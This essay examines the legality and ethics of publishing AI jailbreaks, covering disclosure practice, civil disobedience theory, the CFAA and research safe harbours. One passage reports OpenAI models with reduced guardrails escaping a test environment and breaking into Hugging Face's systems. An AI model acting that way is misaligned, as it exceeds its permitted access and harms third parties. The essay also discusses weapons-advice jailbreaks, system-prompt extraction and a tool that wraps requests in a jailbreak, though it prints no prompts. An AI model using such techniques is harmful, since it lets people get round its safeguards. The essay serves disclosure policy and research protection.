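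Parody is mostly a defence to claims that AI companies have little reason to bring against satirical jailbreakers. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), about 2 Live Crew's version of "Oh, Pretty Woman", the Supreme Court held that parody can be fair use under copyright law, which means lawful copying without permission. According to the Court, satire that borrows a work to mock something else needs a better reason for the copying than parody, which comments on the work it borrows from.

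Someone who posts a company's system prompt with mocking notes could make a good fair use argument, at least for the parts the notes discuss. But fair use would excuse only the copying, and the company could still complain about how the person got the text. In *Corley*, the Second Circuit said that fair use has never guaranteed access to a work by the user's preferred method, and suggested that people who wanted to comment on a film could point a camera at the screen.

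Trademark infringement depends mainly on whether the public is likely to be confused about who made or approved something. A screenshot of DPD's chatbot calling DPD useless is unlikely to confuse anyone. A jailbreaker who sells a foul-mouthed assistant under a version of the company's name faces more legal risk. In *Jack Daniel's v. VIP Products* (2023), a case about a dog toy shaped like a whiskey bottle, the Supreme Court refused special First Amendment protection to a parody that the seller used as its own trademark. The parody could still count as evidence that buyers weren't confused.

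A parody defence would usually be little help to jailbreakers, because companies complain about what they did to the service and seldom about copying. The Barbie Liberation Organization, which put altered dolls on shop shelves, was in much the same position. It would have had a decent parody argument if Mattel had sued over the doll's image, but that argument would not have helped against a shop that objected to strangers putting altered dolls on its shelves.

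### Necessity, motive and leniency

A protester who admits breaking the law may plead necessity, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. The harm generally has to be imminent, the crime has to be a reasonable way to stop it, and there must be no lawful alternative. Protesters usually fail on the last two. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), people who had disrupted a tax office in Tucson said they were trying to stop American spending in El Salvador. The Ninth Circuit ruled that necessity is never available for indirect civil disobedience, which means breaking a law that isn't the target of the protest. The disruption could not end the spending, and the protesters could have lobbied Congress.

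Some courts are more willing to allow a necessity defence. In 2019 a Washington State appeals court ordered a new trial for Ken Ward, a climate activist who had closed a valve on an oil pipeline, because the trial judge hadn't let him argue it. But Ward had at least stopped some oil, whereas making a shop's chatbot swear prevents no harm. A researcher who finds that a chatbot gives out weapons advice has a more serious case, but publishing the jailbreak would increase the danger until the company fixed the flaw, and the researcher could go to the authorities instead.

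Intent is what a person means to do, and motive is why they do it. A user who knowingly enters a closed part of a computer has the intent that the CFAA requires, whether they hope to expose racism or steal a recipe. Satire would be relevant only if it showed that the user lacked that intent, for example because they thought the operator had set up the chatbot as a game for visitors to beat.

Motive can matter a great deal before a charge or after a conviction. Prosecutors may decline to charge a harmless prankster, and federal judges consider the circumstances of the offence and the defendant's character at sentencing. Under the CFAA, the basic offence of obtaining information becomes a felony if the person did it for commercial advantage or private financial gain, so a protester who earns nothing avoids that increase. A company might also decide not to sue because a lawsuit could draw more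 attention than the prank did.

Judges do not have to be lenient, though. The activist Jeremy Hammond broke into the computers of the private intelligence firm Stratfor and passed its emails to WikiLeaks. He told the court that he had acted to expose wrongdoing, but in 2013 the judge sentenced him to ten years in prison, the maximum for the charge he had admitted.

### One exploit in three forms

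Suppose a student finds a wording that gets a popular assistant to answer almost any forbidden question. She could publish it in an academic paper, print its key sentence on a protest shirt, or build a website that adds it to any request and returns the assistant's answer.

| Form | What the public gets | Free speech claim | Main legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic description | An explanation of the flaw and how often it works, without the prompt | Very strong | A claim over how she tested it |
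| Slogan | One line of the prompt and a protest message | Strong, but weaker if the line works by itself | Loss of her account |
| Ready-to-use tool | Jailbroken answers at a click | Weak | Claims that she helped other people break the law |

The paper is speech about a matter of public interest. Publishing it wouldn't excuse anything unlawful she did during the tests, and a company might threaten her anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* cites Edward Felten, a professor threatened with liability if he presented his findings on decrypting protected digital music.

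The shirt is harder to classify because the same sentence can be both a complaint and a working exploit. If a law banned jailbreak prompts for what they do, the protest message wouldn't be a defence, just as the slogan was no defence for the skeleton key. But no such law appears to exist in the United States, and readers can see what the sentence criticises. She would very probably be free to wear the shirt, though the company might close her account for encouraging others to break its terms.

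The website lets people use the prompt without reading or understanding it, so the recipe comparison fails. The nearest precedent in the Congressional Research Service's report is the case of Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer criminally charged under the DMCA's ban on circumvention tools. A jury later acquitted his employer. The student's tool probably falls outside that ban if the Copyright Office is right about prompts. The CFAA also bans trafficking in passwords "or similar information", but only with intent to defraud. Britain's Computer Misuse Act is stricter, because it covers anyone who supplies a program believing it is likely to be used for a hacking offence, provided that what the users do with it is in fact an offence.

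If a case over the website reached court, a protest message on its front page would mostly be evidence of what the student intended. It could help show that she didn't mean to defraud anyone, and a judge might give her a lighter sentence because of it. A prosecutor could use the same message to show that she knew what her tool did.

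## Whether publishing an exploit is coercion, and whether coercion can be justified

Publishing a jailbreak may be wrong even when it is legal. People who publish unfixed flaws often say that a company that ignored a private warning will act once the flaw is public. By that reasoning, publication is a form of pressure, and philosophers disagree about when protesters may use pressure instead of argument.

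### Persuasion and coercion

The most widely accepted definition of civil disobedience comes from the American philosopher John Rawls, in a text reproduced in *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*. He describes it as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of law, usually meant to change a law or government policy. The protester appeals to the majority's sense of justice, acts openly after fair notice, and accepts the legal penalty as a sign of sincerity. Rawls writes that civil disobedience "may warn and admonish" but "is not itself a threat".

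Rawls was writing about a society that is already nearly just, and he set three main conditions for justified civil disobedience. The injustice should be serious and clear, such as denying a minority the vote, and normal political appeals should already have failed. Protesters should also consider what would happen if every group with an equally good case did the same. He added that they have to take into account possible injury to innocent third parties, but he didn't say how much would be too much. He classed coercive disruption as militant action, which he thought was sometimes justified but left out of his theory.

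The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin also distinguished persuasive from non-persuasive strategies. Markovits (2005) reports in *Democratic Disobedience* that Dworkin saw the civil rights protests as making the white majority consider arguments that might change its mind. Dworkin was much more doubtful about coercion by people who merely think a policy unwise. For example, he found it very difficult to justify the 1980s protests against American nuclear missiles in Europe. *Civil Disobedience and Nuclear Protest*, a reply to him, disputes that conclusion.

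Dworkin's distinction poses a problem for many jailbreakers, because a complaint that a company's filters are too weak is about prudence. It becomes a complaint about justice only if the company is knowingly exposing other people to serious danger.

Later writers allow more pressure. Markovits, a Yale law professor, argues that protesters may coerce a society into reconsidering a neglected question, but not into giving the answer they want. The justification ends once the public has reconsidered the question, even if nothing changes. *Domination and Disobedience* (Aitchison, 2018) attributes a similar position to Kimberley Brownlee. She accepts limited pressure to get an issue "onto the table", but thinks that overly radical tactics can undermine a protester's moral case.

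Aitchison defends what he calls "coercive disobedience", which can involve threats, disruption, force or deceit. He thinks getting attention is often not enough. Campaigners won the public argument for cutting fossil fuel emissions long ago, he says, but governments still haven't made the necessary changes, largely because of the industry's influence. He would allow coercion when someone's unchecked power seriously damages other people's lives and also distorts the debate that might have corrected it. Even then, he thinks protesters should give honest reasons, avoid using fear as a weapon, and answer to the people whose interests are most directly at stake.

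Protesters used coercive pressure long before philosophers defended it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*, Martin Luther King Jr. concluded after the Montgomery bus boycott that appeals to conscience also needed "some form of constructive coercive power".

### Blocking a website as a sit-in

Activists were also arguing about digital coercion well before ChatGPT. In December 2010 Anonymous, a loose network of activists and pranksters, launched distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks on companies that had blocked donations to WikiLeaks, flooding their websites with requests from many computers. The group Critical Art Ensemble had already compared such actions to sit-ins, and *The Coming Swarm* (Sauter, 2014) defends them as civil disobedience. In *DDOS as Civil Disobedience*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier agreed that politically motivated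 hacking is part of online civil disobedience.

Waging Nonviolence's *Civil disobedience for the digital age* (2010) said that even calling the attacks property destruction was a stretch, because they did no irreparable harm, though a company might lose revenue. It expressed more reservations about the participants' anonymity. It also quoted Nathan Freitas's warning that people could join with little or no preparation for the consequences. Dutch authorities had already arrested two teenagers.

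In *Hacking as Politically Motivated Civil Disobedience*, the philosopher Kenneth Himma rejects the comparison between digital attacks and sit-ins. He argues that digital attacks typically do much more harm, and that it is wrong to inflict so much harm for a deeply contested view.

Delmas (2018), in *Is Hacktivism the New Civil Disobedience?*, thinks that tests like Himma's are biased against activists, because the internet has no equivalent of the pavement outside a company's headquarters, where they could lawfully protest. But she doesn't accept Sauter's label either, because Anonymous also used computers that it had infected with malicious software, and many of its members enjoyed being villains. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *DDoS and the challenge of civil disobedience on the internet*, Sauter's earlier thesis had recognised the first problem, explaining that websites had become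 too well defended for volunteers alone to block, which encouraged attackers to use other people's computers without permission.

Delmas considers the 2010 attacks vigilantism, but thinks they might still be justified because they endangered nobody and destroyed no data. More generally, she prefers to call covert or evasive protest "uncivil disobedience" and then ask whether it is justified, rather than broaden the word "civil" to include all protest she approves of.

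Publishing a jailbreak is easier to defend than a DDoS attack in one way, because the researcher doesn't take over anyone's computer or block anyone's service. But the researcher can't recall a published exploit, whereas a website comes back when a DDoS attack stops. The researcher also has less control than DDoS attackers over what the exploit does, because anyone who finds it can use it for their own purposes.

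Delmas discusses a case closer to publishing an exploit. A group called the Impact Team exposed the registered users of Ashley Madison, a website for people seeking affairs, supposedly to denounce the site's weak privacy protections. She accepts that exposing a security flaw can be a worthy goal, but argues that naming the users did nothing to serve it.

### How publication puts pressure on a company

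Under full disclosure, a researcher publishes a flaw in detail whether or not the company has fixed it. Supporters argue that a company has little reason to fix a secret flaw, because the customers at risk don't know about it and can't complain. Once the flaw is public, customers, journalists and regulators ask questions, and the repair becomes urgent. Customers can also protect themselves, for example by switching off the faulty feature. One objection is that publication also shows criminals how to exploit the flaw.

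Coordinated disclosure is a compromise that researchers and software companies reached after a long struggle, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. The researcher reports the flaw privately and waits for a limited period, traditionally a few months, before publishing it, but may warn other affected parties in the meantime. Longpre and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement for AI, usually with a limit of 90 days. A fixed deadline pressures a company from the day it gets the report, because delay will no longer keep the flaw secret. If a researcher gives every company the same deadline, it is also harder to use the deadline to punish one of them.

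A permanent non-disclosure agreement removes that pressure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asking why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

Aitchison defines coercion as interfering with someone's choices in order to make them do something they otherwise wouldn't. It can work by deceit, by force, which removes an option, or by deterrence, which makes an option less attractive. A disclosure deadline is deterrence, because the company can still refuse to fix the flaw but its reputation will suffer if it does. Publishing without warning is also coercion if the researcher does it to compel a repair. If the researcher only wants to warn the public or win admirers, publishing isn't coercion in this sense, even though the company may face the same pressure. Annoying a company isn't coercion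 either, so posting screenshots of a chatbot's rude replies usually doesn't count.

By this definition, a careful researcher who sets a deadline is making a threat, but a careless one who publishes everything at once may not be coercing anyone, so coerciveness is a poor guide to whether an act is wrong. The legal definition of coercion can be narrower. In 2006 an appeals court in Frankfurt held that an online demonstration against the airline Lufthansa was not coercion.

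### The Microsoft flaws of 2026

Attackers can quickly take advantage of flaws published without coordination with the vendor. In April 2026 a pseudonymous researcher in a dispute with Microsoft began publishing flaws in Windows and its built-in security software, Defender, under the names Nightmare Eclipse and Chaotic Eclipse. Expert Insights' *Six Windows Zero-Days Dropped Without Warning Show the Cracks in Coordinated Disclosure* (2026) counted six in about six weeks, all with working attack code. The security firm Huntress confirmed that attackers had used at least three within days, and several still had no patch on May 28.

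Microsoft called zero-day releases "never justifiable" and suggested that it could bring cases against people who enable cybercrime, according to The Record's *Microsoft calls zero-day releases never justifiable as researcher threatens more*. It also said that nobody had reported any of the six flaws through its official channels before publication (Lyons, 2026, *Microsoft 0-day feud escalates as researcher threatens another exploit dump*). The researcher had promised a "bone shattering" release on July 14.

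The researcher says Microsoft ignored them first, according to *Microsoft Calls the Zero-Day Dumps Irresponsible. The Researcher Says Microsoft Started It* (Paganini, 2026). Ground News' *Disgruntled 0-day hunter 'humiliated' by Microsoft pledges 'bone shattering drop'* summarises further allegations that Microsoft deleted the researcher's reporting account and withheld payments.

Both accounts could be true, because someone who has lost a reporting account might well stop reporting. Barton-Cooper and Gleave present the case as a reminder of what happens when companies overreach with legal threats or break good-faith commitments, but in doing so they accept more of the researcher's story than the public evidence supports. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft hits out over irresponsible vulnerability disclosure* notes that some people see the researcher as a kind of Robin Hood. The comparison is too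 flattering, since the attackers' victims were people and organisations that used Windows.

CPO Magazine mentions critics who think coordinated disclosure is outdated now that AI models such as Mythos can find hundreds of flaws in minutes. They have a point about long deadlines, because someone else is more likely to find the same flaw while the company works on it. But a company that suddenly has hundreds of flaws to fix needs more time, and publishing them all at once would help attackers most.

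### Breaking terms instead of laws

Publishing an exploit can be coercive without being civil disobedience. Rawls's definition of civil disobedience requires a breach of law, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a basic feature. A jailbreaker in the United States has usually broken only a company's terms, and publishing the prompt is probably lawful too. Publishing is then closer to a boycott, a legal form of protest that can still be coercive because it costs a business money. Aitchison's phrase "coercive disobedience" strictly fits only researchers who break a law in testing or publishing.

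A broader use of "disobedience" is still reasonable. Delmas points out that people can reach an audience online only through companies, whose terms generally give the companies wide discretion and users little protection. Someone who openly breaks those terms to contest that power is doing something like civil disobedience, much as Neufeld's aesthetic disobedience breaks an art-world norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites philosophers who accept banks, insurance companies and private universities as targets of civil disobedience.

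A common objection to coercion in a democracy is that a minority imposes its view on the majority. A user who breaks only a company's terms, such as Anthropic's usage policy, doesn't have to answer this objection, because nobody voted for those terms. But the user has broken a promise and, unlike most citizens who object to a law, could have chosen a different product.

### The argument for publishing, premise by premise

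A researcher who wants to defend publishing an unfixed exploit as justified pressure needs an argument like this one:

1. The flaw exposes people to serious harm, and the company is at fault for leaving it open.
2. The researcher has tried the private channels, and they don't work.
3. Publication imposes a cost on the company, which the company can limit by fixing the flaw.
4. Publication does little harm to other people compared with the harm that a fix would prevent.
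5. The researcher acts openly, with a warning and an honest explanation.
6. The researcher is ready to answer for the consequences.

By this argument, the researcher may publish. Delmas proposes a similar test for leaks of government secrets. The leak should expose serious wrongdoing or something else the public ought to know, and the leaker should take care to limit the harm and try a lawful route first.

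A universal jailbreak that gets weapons advice from a popular chatbot clearly puts people in danger. Showing that the company is at fault is harder, because no developer knows how to prevent every jailbreak. A company that has spent a month working on the flaw has a much better defence than one that never read the report of it.

A personal grudge, such as the one Nightmare Eclipse seems to have had, doesn't make a flaw less serious. Rawls wouldn't accept self-interest as the only ground for civil disobedience, but Delmas hesitates to demand pure motives from whistleblowers, because people with bad motives sometimes reveal things the public needs to know. She seems right, but a grudge is still a good reason to check the researcher's other claims, especially the claim that the company wouldn't listen.

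Few researchers could truthfully say that every private channel had failed. Rawls doesn't require protesters to exhaust all legal means, only to have good reason to think that further appeals would be useless. Rich Barton-Cooper's unanswered report to Elon Musk's AI company is some evidence of that, but a researcher whose email is ignored can still turn to the CERT Coordination Center or government agencies. The suspension of Fable 5 shows how effective an unpublished report can be, since the government acted within days of the model's launch. An unknown researcher can't expect the attention that Amazon's researchers got, but should at least have sought it before publishing.

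Publishing a jailbreak harms the company, but a chatbot company can limit the harm faster than Microsoft can. The model runs on the company's own servers, so a new filter protects everyone at once, without customers having to install it. Publication also harms others. The company's customers have to put up with a hastily made filter that blocks harmless requests, and the same jailbreak may work on a rival's model whose developer had no warning.

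The argument for publishing a jailbreak to force a fix usually fails because publication can harm other people. A more dangerous jailbreak gives the researcher a stronger complaint against the company, but publishing it also does more harm. A harmless prank is safe to publish, but there is no need to force the company to fix it. The argument works best when a flaw endangers a product's own users and they can protect themselves once they know about it. If an assistant is leaking its users' private messages, for example, a public warning lets them stop using it. People can't protect themselves in this way from a stranger who uses a chatbot to plan a poisoning.

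The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several kinds of openness: acting in the open, giving one's name, warning the authorities in advance and taking responsibility afterwards. Nightmare Eclipse published openly but did not give a name or warn Microsoft about the flaws in advance. Edward Snowden secretly copied and leaked documents about American surveillance programmes, then identified himself and defended what he had done. Some philosophers count his leaks as civil disobedience for that reason.

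A researcher can publish under a pseudonym in good faith. Aitchison thinks it is often too much to ask protesters to act in public and accept any punishment when they face intrusive surveillance and disproportionate penalties. If a researcher keeps the same pseudonym for years, readers can also compare new claims with earlier ones. But a pseudonym can hide a conflict of interest, such as a job with a rival company, and makes it hard for people harmed by an exploit to seek compensation. A sensible compromise would be for the researcher to use a pseudonym in public but give their real name to a trusted coordinator.

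A researcher who publishes an exploit can answer for it without volunteering for prison, by explaining the decision, correcting mistakes and helping the company test its repair. Someone who posts an exploit from a throwaway account and disappears does none of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites critics who say that nobody can reasonably expect protesters to accept punishment when they risk very long sentences, such as the ten years Jeremy Hammond received.

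### Four choices for a researcher

Suppose a researcher has found a universal jailbreak that gets weapons advice from a leading chatbot, and the company hasn't fixed it.

| Choice | Pressure on the company | Danger to other people | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | None | The flaw stays open until somebody else reports or misuses it | Only while a repair is under way |
| Private report | Some, if it includes a deadline or also goes to the authorities | Low, unless the report leaks | Immediately |
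| Announcing that the jailbreak exists | Public questions and embarrassment | Attackers learn that it is worth searching for | After the company ignores a report or misses the deadline |
| Publishing the method | The most | Anyone can use it | After a fix, if it no longer works on other models either |

Staying silent about a jailbreak leaves the flaw open for the next person who finds it. Someone else could easily find it, given how many universal jailbreaks researchers have made by combining public techniques. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite Anthropic's warning that a malicious researcher with no legitimate, well-paid way to report a jailbreak might sell it on the black market.

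A private report can also put some pressure on the company. In it, the researcher could give a date on which they will tell the public that the flaw exists. If they also send a copy to the authorities, the company can't quietly ignore the report.

If the date passes without a repair, the researcher can name the model and describe the danger in general terms. This fits Markovits's rule because it makes the company reconsider the problem without dictating the solution. Readers may doubt a claim without proof, so the researcher could ask an independent expert to repeat the test privately and confirm the result. The description also has to be accurate, because a company that finds even one exaggeration can use it to dismiss the rest. Aitchison thinks it's acceptable for protesters to exaggerate somewhat to get attention, but not to lie about basic facts.

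Publishing the method while it still works would put more pressure on the company, but it fails the test on harm to other people. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, many jailbreakers publish their findings on X because the alternative is to sign an agreement that silences them indefinitely. That is a good reason to refuse to sign, but it doesn't justify posting a working weapons jailbreak, because a researcher who hasn't signed can announce that the flaw exists without explaining how to use it.

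### Pressure that endangers other people

The main objection to publishing a working exploit is that it pressures the company by endangering other people. A company fears publication of a weapons jailbreak largely because somebody might use it, so the researcher is using the possible victims as leverage without their consent.

Defenders of publication reply that the company created the danger and the researcher only revealed it. This is fair if attackers already know about the flaw. If they don't, publication gives everyone an exploit that only the researcher had, so the researcher is at fault as well as the company. Aitchison, who is more sympathetic to coercion than most, still expects protesters to take responsibility for the harm they cause.

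Defenders can also point out that people tolerate other protests that put third parties at risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a legal strike by ambulance workers, which may do more harm than minor vandalism. So a risk to third parties doesn't always make a protest wrong. But ambulance workers are withholding their own help, and they can go back to work or keep answering the most urgent calls. A researcher who publishes an exploit gives strangers a new way to do harm and can't take it back.

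A more promising reply is that if companies knew researchers would never publish anything, they would have less reason to fix their flaws, and more people might suffer in the long run. This is a good argument for deadlines, which work best when the company meets them and the researcher never has to carry out the threat.

This argument is weaker for publishing the method of a weapons jailbreak. Rawls asked what would happen if everyone with an equally good case acted the same way. Many people can find universal jailbreaks, and if each of them published the method after one unanswered email, attackers would have a steady supply. When a deadline passes, a researcher can instead announce the jailbreak with an independent expert's confirmation, or give the full method to a government that can order the company to act. Either would put pressure on the company without giving attackers the prompt.

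## What protects a good-faith researcher from suit or prosecution

A researcher who reports a jailbreak privately and waits for the fix could still face a lawsuit, a criminal charge or a closed account. Protections are usually called safe harbours, meaning promises or rules that shield people who meet stated conditions. Each binds only whoever gave it, so a researcher may need several.

### The Justice Department's charging policy

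On May 19, 2022, the Department of Justice directed federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. The policy, section *9-48.000* of the department's manual for prosecutors, covers people who access a computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability in good faith. They must design the work to avoid harming anyone, and use what they learn primarily to make that kind of device or service, or its users, safer. Someone who looks for flaws to extort the owner doesn't qualify.

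The word "solely" sets a standard that is hard for many jailbreakers to meet, because they are also having fun or hoping for attention. Other parts of the policy protect people who aren't researchers. Prosecutors may charge someone with exceeding authorised access only if code or configuration divides the computer into areas, and the person knowingly entered one that was closed to them unconditionally. A chatbot's refusal fits this description poorly, because the same user may get an answer by asking differently. Prosecutors also can't bring such a case under the policy merely because someone broke the terms of a website where anyone can register. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court left open whether a contract can close off part of a computer. For its own cases, the department has mostly decided that a contract can't, except where it bars someone from particular files or accounts in all circumstances.

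One passage is less helpful to jailbreakers because under it even a weak or ineffective technical barrier can show that a person knew the access was unauthorised. A prosecutor who treated a hidden system prompt as a closed area could therefore cite an unreliable filter as evidence of knowledge. Kerr's argument about speed bumps would carry less weight here than it might in court.

Prosecutors have to consult the Justice Department's computer crime section before they charge anyone under the CFAA. If that section advises against a charge of exceeding authorised access, prosecutors need approval from the Deputy Attorney General's office. Defendants can't enforce this internal policy in court. It replaced a 2014 version with immediate effect, and a new version could replace it just as quickly.

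Park and Albert (2024), in *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research*, note that the policy doesn't bind the courts and that most states have their own computer crime laws. Lawyers at Jenner & Block, in Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*, add that it has no effect on civil claims. A company can therefore sue over conduct that federal prosecutors would decline to charge.

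President Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), prioritises CFAA cases involving AI and has no exception for research. It doesn't mention the 2022 policy and probably leaves it in place. But it also directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing the laws on wire fraud and identity fraud, which the 2022 policy doesn't cover.

### Suing before anyone brings a charge

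Researchers who don't want to rely on prosecutors' restraint can try asking a court for a ruling first. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, academics who planned to test employment websites sued the Attorney General. In 2020 the judge read the CFAA in their favour, then dismissed the case as moot because they no longer had anything to fear from that law.

The academics got the answer they wanted, but a district court's opinion doesn't bind other judges. The websites weren't defendants, so they could still close accounts or sue for breach of contract. The 2022 policy later listed creating fictional accounts on hiring websites as conduct prosecutors should not charge, which is very close to what the academics had planned.

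A jailbreaker would now find it harder to challenge a law in court before being charged under it. Courts generally hear such a challenge only if the plaintiff faces a credible threat of prosecution, and the government could point to its own policy against prosecuting good-faith research to show that there is none.

### Flaws that aren't security flaws

Most of these protections were designed for people who look for ways into other people's accounts and data, rather than for researchers who check whether a chatbot gives women worse career advice or deceives its users. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* that the Justice Department's wording had reassured security researchers but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department for guidance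 on AI.

The department's definition mentions safety only as a use for the results. The research itself must concern a security flaw or vulnerability. A jailbreak that unlocks weapons advice arguably qualifies, since it defeats a safeguard, but a sexist answer to an ordinary question is hard to call a vulnerability.

The person asking ordinary questions also has less need of the policy, because they haven't bypassed a safeguard. Their main risks are a contract claim and a closed account, and a prosecutor's policy protects against neither. The gap most exposes researchers who use a jailbreak to study bias or deception, because they have bypassed a safeguard but may not be able to call the work security research.

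### HackerOne's standard promise

HackerOne launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on January 20, 2026 to fill this gap. An organisation that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and to take no legal action over it (HackerOne, 2026). The organisation also grants researchers limited exemptions from its terms of service and supports them if a third party brings a claim over authorised research. According to HackerOne's guide for customers, the protection covers unintended outputs and safety bypasses, so a jailbreak can qualify even if it is not a security flaw, as can many tests for bias.

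The guide also sets two principles that many companies' own promises lack. A company shouldn't decide by itself whether research was in good faith, and it can't retroactively withdraw protection from research that qualified. If the two sides disagree, HackerOne tells them to look to common best practice but names nobody to settle the dispute.

New programmes on HackerOne get its older safe harbour for conventional security research by default, but they have to opt in to the AI version, which only HackerOne can then switch off. HackerOne's announcement of the AI version named no adopters. Anthropic appears there as a customer, but the AI safe harbour field is blank in HackerOne's record of Anthropic's bounty policy, dated May 2026. An earlier Anthropic programme, now closed, had the conventional safe harbour but excluded red-teaming and adversarial testing of models.

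Adopting the safe harbour doesn't change which findings a programme accepts. The safe harbour covers only systems the adopter owns or controls. A shop whose chatbot runs on Claude could authorise tests of its own system prompt and filters, but not of Anthropic's model.

### What companies promise on their own

In its bounty policy, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that, "in our sole determination", makes a good-faith effort to follow its rules. HackerOne advises against this arrangement. In a 2024 post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Longpre and colleagues objected to similar wording at Anthropic and Meta because it could deter honest researchers. Anthropic can change the policy at any time, but the old version still applies to flaws already disclosed.

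Jailbreaks fall outside the programme, and Anthropic's policy doesn't say whether the safe harbour covers people who report them by email. Anthropic invites questions about whether planned research fits its guidelines, so a careful researcher would ask before starting and keep the answer.

The conditions also limit how much pressure a researcher can put on Anthropic. A report must be unconditional and free of threats, so setting a publication deadline might break the conditions. The researcher also must not reveal that the flaw exists without Anthropic's written permission, so announcing an unfixed jailbreak would break them, even if the method is left out. A researcher who does either may be acting responsibly but shouldn't count on the safe harbour.

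In 2024, OpenAI widened its legal promise to cover academic safety research and "model vulnerability research". At the time, Cohere permitted adversarial attacks on its service but made no explicit legal promise. OpenAI now bans unsolicited safety testing, so researchers should check that its 2024 wording still applies before relying on it.

The wording of a company's promise can matter in a prosecution as well as in a lawsuit by the company. GitHub, the code-hosting service, describes research that follows its bounty policy as "authorized" under the CFAA and the DMCA. The CFAA offence depends on a lack of authorisation, so GitHub's permission should help a researcher defend against that charge. A company that only promises not to sue hasn't necessarily authorised the research. IBM (2025) defines good faith much as the Justice Department does but adds that the research must avoid harm to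 IBM, which an opposing lawyer might stretch to include embarrassment.

A company cannot authorise access to someone else's computers, which matters more when the system being tested can act on the internet. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) describes a July test in which several OpenAI models with reduced guardrails escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The three lawyers think a company in that position could face a CFAA claim based on recklessness, and that a risk assessment written beforehand could be an effective defence. No court has ruled on the question. An independent tester who jailbreaks an agent would be wise to cut its internet connection and record the precautions taken.

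### Research that crosses borders

The Justice Department's policy binds only American federal prosecutors. Park and Albert warn that research done in the United States can create liability in other countries if it affects people or systems there, and that the CFAA also seems to reach worldwide.

In Britain, the owner's permission is again the best protection, because access with consent is not an offence under the Computer Misuse Act. A company that describes research as authorised comes close to giving consent, whereas a promise not to sue leaves more doubt about whether it has consented. Permission also helps under the European Union's directive. HackerOne says its conventional safe harbour follows recommendations on disclosure policies from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but these don't bind prosecutors in any member state.

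### A safe harbour in law

Longpre and colleagues asked companies for voluntary promises. Three months later, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) asked Congress to extend the safe harbour for social media research in a proposed law, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, to cover generative AI too. They also wanted the Defense Department's bug bounty for AI models, which Congress had limited to security flaws, to include unsafe behaviour. Multiple companies had indicated that they wouldn't change their policies until the government required them to.

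That is a good argument for a statute. A voluntary scheme attracts companies that already welcome testing, while those with more to hide can stay out. Congress could also bind both prosecutors and private plaintiffs, which no company can do.

*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) reviews ten bills on advanced AI from seven states, including four that had become law. None of the bills punishes researchers, but none has a safe harbour for people who use these models in authorised security work. Disclose.io fears that developers with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks will refuse more requests from legitimate testers, though it labels this an inference. It prefers Connecticut's law, which defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation and so excludes authorised tests. A developer can still treat such a test as misuse under that law.

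One objection to any safe harbour is that criminals will claim it. Foley & Lardner's *New DOJ CFAA Enforcement Policy Offers Solace* warned that the 2022 policy might encourage attackers to pose as researchers. The people behind Kriminal, for example, could say they were only testing Grok.

Supporters reply that the protection would be conditional. Under the proposal by Longpre and colleagues, researchers would have to be able to show afterwards that they had obeyed the law and the disclosure rules. Someone who sold a jailbreak to subscribers and never reported it would not be protected. This reply is convincing for lawsuits and prosecutions, where a court has time to examine the evidence. It is less convincing for account suspensions, because a company may have to act within minutes on prompts that look the same whoever wrote them. The proposal therefore also relies on advance vetting or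 appeals.

If a court decides only afterwards whether a researcher acted in good faith, a cautious researcher may avoid the work despite the legal protection. Lawmakers could reduce that worry by setting conditions that researchers can check for themselves, such as reporting the flaw within a fixed number of days and not selling it to anyone else.

Klyman and colleagues go too far when they write that safety testing adds no safety risk because foreign adversaries would find the flaws anyway. A tester can lose control of a dangerous answer, and some criminals are much less capable than a foreign intelligence service. Their other reply, that only research done under strict rules would qualify for protection, is better.

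### Four people with the same jailbreak

Suppose four people find the same jailbreak in a popular assistant. One works under contract, one takes part in a bounty programme, one is an academic with no ties to the developer, and one posts anonymously.

| Person | Best protection | How they could lose it | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted tester | Written permission | Testing beyond the agreed scope | A claim by an owner who never agreed |
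| Bounty participant | The programme's safe harbour | Breaking its rules, including those on publication | The company's own judgement of good faith |
| Unaffiliated academic | The charging policy, if the flaw concerns security | Continuing after a clear order to stop | A contract claim or a closed account |
| Anonymous poster | The narrow reading of the CFAA | Returning after the company revokes access | No evidence of good faith |

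A tester working under contract is the safest, provided the right company signed the contract. Park and Albert advise researchers to get written permission for every resource they will use and to check that it comes from the real owner. If a shop hires someone to attack a chatbot that runs on Claude, the tester should ask for evidence that Anthropic has also agreed.

A bounty participant gets similar protection only for work the programme covers. Anthropic's bounty rules require testers to use a HackerOne email address and label their requests with their HackerOne name, which gives them a record that distinguishes their work from an attack. In the private jailbreak programmes, the confidentiality agreement is the greater legal risk, because a participant who publishes without consent could face a contract claim even if every test was permitted.

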